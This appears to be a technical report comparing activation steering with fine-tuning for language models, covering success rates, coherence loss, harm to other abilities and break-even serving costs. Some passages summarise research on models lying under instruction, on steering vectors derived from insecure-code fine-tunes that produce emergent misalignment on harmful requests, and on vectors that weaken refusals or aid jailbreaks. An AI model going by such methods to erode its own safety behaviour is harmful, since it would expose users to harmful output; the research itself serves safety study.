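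FLAS and HyperSteer have since outscored the prompt on this model, but their advantage shrinks or disappears on Gemma-2-9B. Simpler edits have also improved. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA's AxBench score when a supervised process selects and labels the features. Steering with such a feature usually means adding a fixed vector, as DiffMean does, so DiffMean's low score is probably due more to how it chooses the direction than to any limit of fixed vectors.

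*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* similarly attributes much of the gap to the data used to find the vector and the choice of layer. Its method changes a hidden state only if that state falls below a threshold along the honesty direction. On Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the score on MASK, a test of whether models lie under instruction, from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. In a version of the party game *Among Us*, steering only the two impostors, who have to lie to win, raised the other players' win rate from 49% to as much as 95%.

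These effects are large, but the study doesn't test a prompted or fine-tuned model the same way, so it doesn't show which method works best. It does cover a situation that AxBench leaves out, where the system prompt tells the model to misbehave. An operator can't rely on another instruction to override that prompt.

### Finding a strength that works

Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers to find out when fixed vectors work. They tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many steering strengths, using three models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights. GPT-5-nano labelled an answer a success if it expressed the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

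Between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and on how the researchers found the vector. These averages appear to include strengths that a sensible operator would not choose. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because answers left out the concept when the edit was weak and got worse when it was strong. But with all concepts pooled, the success rate stayed low at every strength.

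The main reason is that each concept needs a different steering strength. For some concepts, a small increase takes the model from no visible effect to incoherent text, while others work across a wide range. The right strength also varies between prompts, though less than between concepts. An operator steering towards one concept can tune the strength for it and should do better than these averages.

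Formatting was the hardest thing to steer. Steering towards concepts such as using emojis or writing in capitals succeeded 7–15% of the time, compared with 13–30% for concepts such as asking a clarifying question. An operator who wants a particular format would do better to request it in the prompt or, for something like capitals, convert the text afterwards.

A steering vector can also push some answers the wrong way, as several earlier studies cited in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found. One possible cause is that most steering vectors are averages over training pairs. If the contrast along some direction is +3 in 60% of the pairs and −1 in the other 40%, the average is +1.4, so the vector looks useful even though it points the wrong way for that 40%.

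### Loss of coherence

Braun and colleagues steered 13 models while they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. Steering strengths up to about 1.5 usually changed the sentiment without much harm to the text. Above 2, the models began to invent facts that fitted the requested sentiment or topic, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. Invented facts are the more dangerous error, but a fluency check would miss them because the summary may still read well.

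The steering vector for toxic language had almost no effect up to a strength of 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid such language. At strengths high enough to produce toxicity, the text was incoherent. Larger models tolerated strong steering better than smaller ones, but they also followed written instructions better, so steering no longer had an advantage over prompting.

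Combining an instruction with a vector worked better than using either alone. On Gemma 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with an instruction changed the sentiment about as much as one at strength 1.5 without an instruction, and the weaker edit is much less likely to damage the answer.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how well steering works. Xu and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more truthful, and one vector raised its multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.6% to 62.7%. When the model wrote its own answers, the same method raised accuracy only from 43.5% to 45.3%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, LoReFT, an edit trained on the task, produced the largest gain on written answers, from 27.2% to 33.4%, but lowered the model's fluency score from 3.90 to 3.13.

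Steering can also make answers worse over a long conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a fixed vector kept Llama's answers compassionate over ten turns, but they became less coherent and more repetitive, which a test with single questions would not have shown.

### Damage to other abilities

The same study found that fixed vectors lowered scores on general knowledge and conversation tests, even at the strengths that the researchers had selected as best. A fixed vector changes every hidden state, including those that already look honest. The edit that preserved abilities best makes a correction in proportion to the problem. If ρ is the hidden state's component along the honesty direction v̂, and m is the threshold, then:

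h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

One edit barely moves a hidden state that is just below the threshold. Another, which raises every low value to the same target, reduced Llama's general abilities when the researchers steered for honesty. The hidden states for ordinary questions often fell near or below the threshold, so this edit changed many that had nothing to do with lying.

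Fine-tuning can damage abilities too, which is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and if the new data contains no examples of those tasks, the training objective does nothing to preserve performance on them. Xu and colleagues give this damage as a reason to prefer steering.

How much a model forgets depends on the training method. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA preserved more of the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning, but usually learned less of the new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same improvement on the new task. It links forgetting to how far training moves the model's output probabilities from the original ones. An operator who only wants a warmer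 tone can therefore limit forgetting with a small adapter, a short run and some ordinary examples in the training data.

Neither activation-level control nor fine-tuning is always safer. In tests by Weng and colleagues, the trained steering vector BiPO damaged a model's mathematical ability far more than a careful fine-tuning run should.

### Harmful behaviour outside the training task

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first found it in models trained to write insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a steering vector can also cause it.

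They fine-tuned models on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts, and averaged the differences between their hidden states. They then added the resulting vectors to the original models at a strength of 3. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark that were both harmful and coherent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with the vectors |
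|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. But a steering strength of 3 exaggerates the change that fine-tuning made. On Qwen3.5-27B, a strength of 1 produced one harmful answer to 313 requests, and a strength of 2.5 produced 117. A strength of 5 produced none because only four answers were coherent, so an operator who looked only at harmful answers could mistake that setting for a safe one.

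Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code didn't cause a comparable increase, so this experiment gives little reason to worry about using a vector for a friendly tone. Other work that Cao and colleagues cite is more worrying for ordinary users. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that vectors meant for harmless purposes, such as formatting output as JSON, made jailbreaks more successful.

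Fine-tuning has the same problem, since training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. With either method, the tests before release should include harmful requests, even if the operator only intends to change the model's tone.

### Undoing a change

An operator can switch off an activation edit for the next request, although earlier answers and cached prompts may still carry its effects. Withdrawing a fine-tuned model is nearly as easy if the operator has kept the original weights. The server can stop using an unmerged adapter at once, and replacing a merged model takes only a short restart. A company that downloaded only the merged weights may not have the original model to restore.

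Undoing only part of a change is harder. Suppose fine-tuning made a model warmer but also more willing to help with crimes. The adapter's weights produce both effects, and there is no simple way to pick out which ones to delete. The operator can run an unmerged adapter at reduced strength, computing W₀x + γBAx with γ below 1, but this may weaken the warmth as much as the harmful behaviour. The alternative is to correct the data and train again. A steering vector can also mix behaviours, but recomputing one takes seconds.

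Activation edits can sometimes repair a model damaged by fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Edits along an honesty direction found in the original model raised the score to between 74.6% and 79.4%. An operator may therefore be able to keep using a vector after fine-tuning the same base model. However, such training can damage more than honesty, so a higher MASK score doesn't prove that the model is safe again.

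### What failures add to the bill

If an operator can recognise failed answers and try again, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, a usable answer takes 1/p attempts on average. Relative to one answer from the unmodified model:

cost per usable answer = (1 + overhead) × relative answer length / p

The success rates here are illustrative, except for the 22%, which is the rate that Fan and colleagues found for DiffMean on Gemma-2-2B:

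| Method | Overhead | Relative length | Success rate | Cost per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged adapter | 0% | 1 | 95% | 1.05 |
| Well-tuned steering vector | 2% | 1 | 80% | 1.28 |
| Poorly tuned steering vector | 2% | 1 | 22% | 4.64 |
| RE-Control | 42% | 1 | 95% | 1.49 |

The well-tuned vector costs 21% more per usable answer than the adapter, and nearly all of the difference comes from failures. The table leaves out the cost of checking each answer. Its figures also depend on failures being independent, but if the strength is wrong for a prompt, a retry with the same edit will probably fail too. In that case, the server should change the strength or use another method.

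A server can save money by stopping bad answers early and retrying. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether steering will succeed by comparing the hidden states of the first six tokens with those from an unedited pass over the same text. If 22% of attempts succeed, getting one successful 128-token answer takes about 4.5 times the decoding work of a single attempt. Perfect predictions would reduce that to about 1.2 times, not counting the extra unedited passes. The real classifier scores about 0.72 out of 1 on concepts not seen in training, so it would let some failures through and reject some good answers.

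Falling back on a larger model can be expensive even when failures are rare. If the larger model costs ten times as much per answer and 10% of edited answers fail, the fallback costs about as much as all the edited answers combined. Users also wait longer, because the server can't show an answer until it passes the check.

Some failures can't be detected automatically, so people or a judge model have to check a sample of live answers. Estimating a failure rate of around 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers. A fine-tuned model needs the same check, but an operator who uses many vectors or adapters needs a separate sample for each.

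### How answer length changes the comparison

Failures can also make answers longer, because a model that gets stuck repeating itself may continue until it reaches the token limit. If 5% of answers run to 2,048 tokens and the rest take 128, the average rises from 128 to 224 tokens. This 75% increase is far larger than the overhead of a well-implemented fixed edit.

Editing activations can also shorten a model's output. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before giving an answer, even when the question is easy. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 mathematics problems to find separate vectors for carrying out a calculation, checking it and switching to a new approach. They strengthened the calculation vector and suppressed the other two at the boundaries between reasoning steps. They report that this cut tokens by 40% and improved accuracy on mathematics problems in two small DeepSeek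 models.

The higher accuracy may come partly from the 8,192-token limit. A model that reasons for too long can reach the limit before it answers, so shorter reasoning would raise accuracy even if the quality of the reasoning stayed the same.

With EasySteer's overhead of about 7% for long answers in large batches, using 40% fewer tokens would reduce the cost per answer by 36%. The saving depends on how the server runs the edit, and a 40% loss of throughput would cancel it. The example code that Xu and colleagues publish for this task uses eager mode, in which Blum and colleagues measured losses of 56–82%. At those losses, the shorter answers would cost 1.4 to 3.3 times as much as the original long answers would cost on a server with CUDA graphs.

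Fine-tuning could also teach a model to reason more briefly. An operator could train an adapter on the shortest correct solutions, including any that the edited model produced. If this shortened the answers by the same 40%, the operator would keep the whole saving after merging the adapter into the model.

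## Total cost and the break-even volume

An operator pays for preparation once but for overhead on every token. If fine-tuning costs more to prepare and an activation edit costs more per token, the edit is cheaper at first, but fine-tuning becomes cheaper once the model has processed enough tokens. The break-even volume is the number of tokens at which their total costs are equal.

### The formula

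Let F be the one-time cost of fine-tuning and S the one-time cost of the edit. The unmodified model costs c per token, the edit has an overhead of f, and the fine-tuned model has an overhead of g. After V tokens, the totals are:

fine-tuning = F + (1 + g)cV

edit = S + (1 + f)cV

Setting the two equal and solving for V gives the break-even volume:

V* = (F − S) / ((f − g)c)

The numerator is the extra money that fine-tuning takes at the start, and the denominator is what it saves on each token. The signs determine which method is cheaper:

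| One-time costs | Overheads | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| F > S | f > g | the edit up to V*, then fine-tuning |
| F > S | f ≤ g | the edit at every volume |
| F < S | f ≥ g | fine-tuning at every volume |
| F < S | f < g | fine-tuning up to V*, then the edit |

A steering vector stored in the model's weights belongs in the second row if it takes less preparation than fine-tuning. Neither method has any overhead, so fine-tuning saves nothing per token and never makes up for its extra preparation. *RAS* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to compare two ways of testing model checkpoints for safety. It divides the set-up time by the time saved per checkpoint, and notes that a method that saves no time per checkpoint never recovers its set-up time.

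### Break-even volumes at current prices

DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*, last verified on 1 December 2026, lists Ministral 3 14B at $0.20 per million tokens for both input and output. Fireworks AI's *Serverless Pricing* gives the same rate for models with 4 to 16 billion weights, a range that includes Vicuna-7B.

The table uses this price and a merged fine-tuned model, so g is zero. The overheads are measurements from earlier sections, but the volumes come from the formula, and nobody has tested them in a real deployment.

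| Edit | f | V* if F − S = $20 | V* if F − S = $500 | V* if F − S = $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control, Falcon-7B | 1.88 | 53 million | 1.3 billion | 66 billion |
| RE-Control, Vicuna-7B | 0.42 | 240 million | 6.0 billion | 298 billion |
| EasySteer, all layers, long answers in batches | 0.069 | 1.4 billion | 36 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| OrigaMI, average | 0.0184 | 5.4 billion | 136 billion | 6.8 trillion |
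| Fixed vector stored in the weights | 0 | none | none | none |

With a 200-token prompt and a 128-token answer, 6 billion tokens is about 18 million requests. A service with a million requests a day reaches that volume in 18 days, while one with 10,000 a day takes five years.

The break-even volume depends as much on the price per token as on the overhead. Xu and colleagues tested EasySteer on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and Fireworks AI charges $0.10 per million tokens for models that small. At that price, EasySteer's break-even volume rises from 36 billion tokens to 72 billion. Fireworks AI also halves its prices for batch jobs, which would double RE-Control's break-even volume on Vicuna to 12 billion tokens.

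These are small sums for most companies. Generating six billion tokens with the unmodified model costs about $1,200 at $0.20 per million, so a few hours of an engineer's time can cost more than the overhead of activation-level control.

### What the one-time difference includes

Training compute alone rarely accounts for a $500 difference. According to Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026), Fireworks AI charged $0.50 per million training tokens in July 2026 for supervised LoRA training on models with up to 16 billion weights, and $1.00 for DPO. At those rates, the 5-million-token job from the section on preparation would cost $2.50. The DPO run that Kong and colleagues compared with RE-Control processes about 105 million tokens and would cost $105.

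Renting the hardware directly appears cheaper still. At DigitalOcean's price of $4.41 per hour for an H100, the DPO run would cost about $13.50 and RE-Control's preparation about $5.80. Given that $7.70 difference, the total costs of fine-tuning and RE-Control would be equal after roughly 90 million tokens. The smaller LoRA job takes seven minutes and would cost 51 cents. That is less than RE-Control's preparation, so an operator who already has good training examples would save money from the first token by fine-tuning.

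If training compute is the only one-time cost, the break-even volume is proportional to the number of training tokens:

served tokens per training token = (training price / c) / (f − g)

For supervised LoRA training, a training token costs 2.5 times as much as a served token. At RE-Control's 42% overhead on Vicuna, the added cost of serving about six tokens therefore equals the price of one training token. At EasySteer's 6.9% overhead, it takes about 36 served tokens. Providers also charge for repeated passes over the training data. Together AI's *Pricing*, for instance, bases the bill on all tokens processed during training and validation.

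Labor creates larger cost differences. At $100 an hour, $500 pays for five hours of an engineer's time. Writing 10,000 training examples by hand takes 833 hours, which costs about $25,000 at $30 an hour. The last column of the table covers this case, where an operator has a reward model for RE-Control but no examples for fine-tuning. If both methods need the same data, its cost cancels out.

Labour can also make the edit more expensive. If a steering plugin takes one more hour a month to maintain than a fine-tuned model, at $100 an hour, the extra labour cancels the edit's initial $500 saving in five months, even if the edit has no other overhead.

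### When GPUs are rented by the hour

An operator who edits hidden states usually rents GPUs by the hour, so the price per token depends on how heavily they are used. An H100 generating 64 answers at a time, at 16 milliseconds per step, produces 14.4 million tokens an hour. At DigitalOcean's hourly price, that is $0.31 per million generated tokens, not counting prefill. Fireworks AI charges $8.00 an hour for an H100, or $0.56 per million. With a $500 difference, RE-Control's break-even volume on Vicuna falls to 3.9 billion tokens at DigitalOcean's price and 2.1 billion at Fireworks AI's.

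This calculation is misleading if the GPU is often idle. At a tenth of the traffic, the average price per token is ten times as high, so the formula makes the overhead look ten times as expensive. The overhead may be free, because RE-Control's updates use GPU time that the operator has already paid for. But if the edit requires a second GPU, the bill rises by about $3,200 a month at DigitalOcean's price, enough to pay back $500 in five days. Small operators can therefore get a better estimate by comparing how many GPUs they need at peak times with and without the edit. The formula is better suited to larger fleets.

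Fine-tuning and activation edits can both require a dedicated GPU, so counting that charge only against fine-tuning makes it look too expensive. According to Fireworks AI's *Cost structure*, LoRA models require a dedicated deployment with its own GPU, whereas customers can use many unmodified models on shared hardware. An activation edit normally requires a dedicated GPU as well. Fireworks AI's newer price page also mentions serving fine-tuned models on shared hardware. Where that is available, fine-tuning avoids the dedicated GPU charge that the edit still incurs.

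### Answer length, failures and several objectives

The simple formula assumes that both methods produce equally long answers and succeed equally often. To drop that assumption, use the earlier multiplier for the cost of a usable answer:

m = (1 + overhead) × relative answer length / success rate

V* = (F − S) / ((m_edit − m_tuned)c)

V is now the number of tokens in usable answers of normal length. If a steering vector with 2% overhead succeeds as often as a fine-tuned model, a $500 difference in upfront cost takes 125 billion tokens to pay back. With the success rates assumed earlier, 80% for the vector and 95% for the fine-tuned model, it takes only 11 billion. Improving the vector's success rate would save far more than speeding up the server.

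Answer length can change which method costs less. EasySteer's reasoning edit used 40% fewer tokens, so its multiplier is about 0.64 when the server runs it efficiently. If fine-tuning left answers at their original length, it would cost more than the edit at any volume.

With K objectives, an operator who fine-tunes pays F for each one. Some edits share part of their preparation, so their one-time cost is S₀ + Ks, where S₀ covers the shared work and s the work for each objective:

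V* = (KF − S₀ − Ks) / ((m_edit − m_tuned)c)

This V covers all the objectives together. With RE-Control, the operator can reuse the stored answers and hidden states for each new reward, so each further objective takes about 48 minutes on one GPU instead of 80 and costs about $3.50 at DigitalOcean's price. A DPO run costs about $10 more, and on Vicuna it recovers that difference after about 120 million tokens per objective.

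Choosing the strength of each steering vector also adds to s. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compares two ways to do this. One tests 14 strengths for each trained vector, and the other trains the strength and direction together. Joint training takes more preliminary tuning, equivalent to 768 of these tests, so it takes less tuning overall only after 768 / 14, or about 55 vectors. An operator with only a few objectives is better off testing strengths after training.

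*Steerable by Design* (2026) moves even more of the cost into shared preparation by training a model from the start to follow descriptions of concepts. Each new concept then needs only a one-sentence description, whereas DiffMean needs 144 generated examples and LoRA needs a new training run. The paper's model has 3 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens. That training would take about 6,250 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, or about $28,000 at DigitalOcean's price. A developer who has to train a model anyway would pay most of this already, but training a new model would make little sense for a company that only wants to adjust an existing one.

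### Published comparisons

Some published break-even counts are much lower than those in the table. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies pairs of skills that interfere when a model must use both in one call. The operator can call the model twice, which needs no training, or train a repair that makes one call enough. For batched requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B on an H100, one call took 12.2 milliseconds per request and two calls took 23.8. Training broke even after about 11,115 requests.

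These figures imply that the training took about 129 seconds, which costs 16 cents at DigitalOcean's price. The second call adds 95% to the serving time, more than twice RE-Control's overhead on Vicuna. The count leaves out labour and compares fine-tuning with a method with very high overhead, so its low value agrees with the formula.

In the same experiment, the break-even count depended heavily on batching. When requests ran one at a time, one call took 457 milliseconds and two took 913, so using one call instead of two would make up for 129 seconds of training after only 283 requests. A repair trained on just eight labelled examples had an estimated break-even count of 112, but it reached only 55% accuracy, compared with 100% for two calls, so the break-even count alone is a poor basis for choosing a repair.

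*Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) avoids a compute-heavy search during generation without fine-tuning. It starts from LatentSeek, which optimises hidden states separately for every question, and replaces that search with one vector, the average difference between hidden states from correct and incorrect solutions. The server adds the vector only when a hidden state points too far away from the vector's direction, which happens for about 30% of tokens.

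On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, LatentSeek took 106.8 seconds per problem and the precomputed vector took 10.6, about the same as ordinary generation. The time saved would pay back a few dollars of preparation almost immediately. But accuracy was 52.0% with no edit, 50.0% with LatentSeek and 44.8% with the vector, so on this test the operator would do best not to edit the model.

Accuracy on Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 76% to 91%, but Egbuna and colleagues also got 91% with the vector's strength set to zero, so the vector can't be responsible for the improvement. Their timings support replacing a slow edit with a fixed one, but don't show that the fixed edit keeps the benefit. In tests by Kong and colleagues, a fixed vector won fewer comparisons than RE-Control, so some of the benefit can be lost.

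An edit that depends on the input can also have low overhead. Weng and colleagues timed FineSteer, which computes a new vector for every query, on an A800 GPU and reported negligible extra latency per token. The low break-even volumes in the table apply to edits that require a lot of computation per token, such as RE-Control's.

### One stable objective at high volume

Suppose a company wants every answer from its chatbot to have the same warm tone, and the chatbot receives a million requests a day. With 328 tokens per request, it processes about 120 billion tokens a year. The unmodified model would cost $24,000 at $0.20 per million. Compared with a merged adapter that costs $500 more to prepare, the edits work out as follows:

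| Edit | Extra serving cost per year | Time for fine-tuning to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Control, at Vicuna's overhead | $10,100 | 18 days |
| EasySteer, all layers | $1,650 | 110 days |
| OrigaMI, average | $440 | 414 days |
| Fixed vector stored in the weights | $0 | never |

The company should fine-tune rather than use RE-Control unless it expects to change the tone within weeks. The choice between fine-tuning and a fixed vector depends more on how often each succeeds. If the vector succeeds 80% of the time and the fine-tuned adapter 95%, fine-tuning breaks even after 39 days, even when the vector is stored in the weights.

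The comparison also depends on how often the company replaces its base model, because it has to prepare the edit or the adapter again each time. With a new model every six months, fine-tuning has to pay for itself within 60 billion tokens. It would still become cheaper than EasySteer within that volume, but not cheaper than OrigaMI.

### Thousands of per-user settings

If 5,000 users each want their own writing style, running 5,000 merged models would be impractical, so the operator would serve unmerged adapters. By the earlier estimate, a batch with 32 different adapters has an overhead of about 10%. Steering vectors in an efficient engine have an overhead of about 2%. If both methods work equally well and the vectors take less preparation, steering costs less than fine-tuning at any volume.

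Training an adapter for each user might still cost more overall than using vectors, even if adapters succeed more often. If each adapter costs $2.50 to train and each vector costs 10 cents, including a search over 14 strengths, and 95% of adapters and 80% of vectors succeed, the break-even volume is about 100 million tokens per user. Someone who makes ten requests a day would take more than 80 years to reach it.

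This result depends on the amount of training data. An adapter trained on only 100 examples would cost a few cents, less than finding and testing the vector. If the adapter still succeeded 95% of the time, it would be cheaper from the start. The operator could test whether 100 examples are enough in a trial with a few dozen users before choosing either method.

Hosting limits may decide the choice first. Fireworks AI allows up to 100 LoRA adapters on one deployment, so 5,000 users with one adapter each would need 50 deployments. Running one H100 in each around the clock would cost $292,000 a month. An operator can avoid this limit by hosting S-LoRA, which can serve thousands of adapters from one machine, but this takes about as much expertise as running a server for steering vectors.

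Vectors also suit settings that users can adjust gradually. A formality slider, for example, needs only one vector, applied at different strengths. But an instruction in the prompt may be enough for styles that are easy to describe.

### A correction needed within hours

Suppose an update makes a customer-service model agree with false claims about refunds. The operator needs a temporary correction the same day, to use for three days while a permanent one is tested. At a million requests a day, the model processes about 1 billion tokens over those three days.

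The overhead for those three days costs $14 with EasySteer and $83 with RE-Control on Vicuna. If fine-tuning costs $500 more to prepare than either method, both methods are cheaper overall. If it costs only $20 more, EasySteer is still cheaper than fine-tuning, but RE-Control is not.

Speed probably matters more to this operator than either sum. Every hour of delay leaves about 42,000 requests without the correction. If one in a thousand leads to a wrongly promised refund of $20, that hour costs more than $800. The operator can include this in the formula by adding each method's waiting cost to its one-time cost.

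A steering vector takes seconds to compute and a small LoRA adapter takes minutes to train, so most of the time goes to collecting examples and testing the result. The vector needs fewer examples, and the operator can change its strength without retraining. It loses this advantage if the server can't run activation edits yet, because installing and testing a plugin could easily take longer than training an adapter. RE-Control would be a poor choice in an emergency unless its value function already existed, since preparing one takes over an hour of GPU time before the search for good settings begins.

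The operator can also use both methods, deploying a vector on the first day and replacing it with a fine-tuned model once the model passes its tests. The operator then pays both F and S, but the vector's overhead lasts only a few days.

### Response-time limits

In the formula, slower answers only add cost, but some products also have a deadline. By the earlier estimate, a server that takes 15 milliseconds per token would take 40 with RE-Control, so a 128-token answer would take 5.1 seconds instead of 1.9. A product that has to finish that answer within three seconds could not use RE-Control, regardless of cost.

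Renting more GPUs lets the server handle more requests at once, but it doesn't solve this problem because the 30 updates for each token still have to run one after another. To solve it, the operator would have to make each update faster, use fewer updates or generate shorter answers.

Whether the delay matters depends on how people use the text. At 40 milliseconds per token, the server still writes 25 tokens a second, faster than most people read, so a chat user who sees the answer appear gradually may not mind. The delay is serious for programs that have to wait for the complete answer and for reasoning models that write a long hidden draft. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the user would wait 200 seconds for the answer to begin, instead of 75.

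Kong and colleagues advise users who prioritise real-time inference to put the extra computation into training. The timings support this advice for RE-Control, but it is too broad for activation edits in general, because a fixed vector adds almost no delay when implemented well and none when stored in the weights.

Recommending fine-tuning only to users who need fast answers is also too narrow. A company that summarises documents overnight doesn't need fast answers, but it would still save money by fine-tuning after 12 billion tokens, assuming half-price batch rates, a $500 difference in upfront cost, and RE-Control's overhead on Vicuna.

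Kong and colleagues recommend test-time methods such as RE-Control to people without the resources for fine-tuning. Fewer people are in that position now that a hosted provider will train a LoRA adapter on 5 million tokens for $2.50. Preparing RE-Control also takes more GPU time than that training job. The recommendation makes most sense for someone who already has a reward model, can't send data to a training service, and has a GPU with enough memory to run the model but not to train an adapter.
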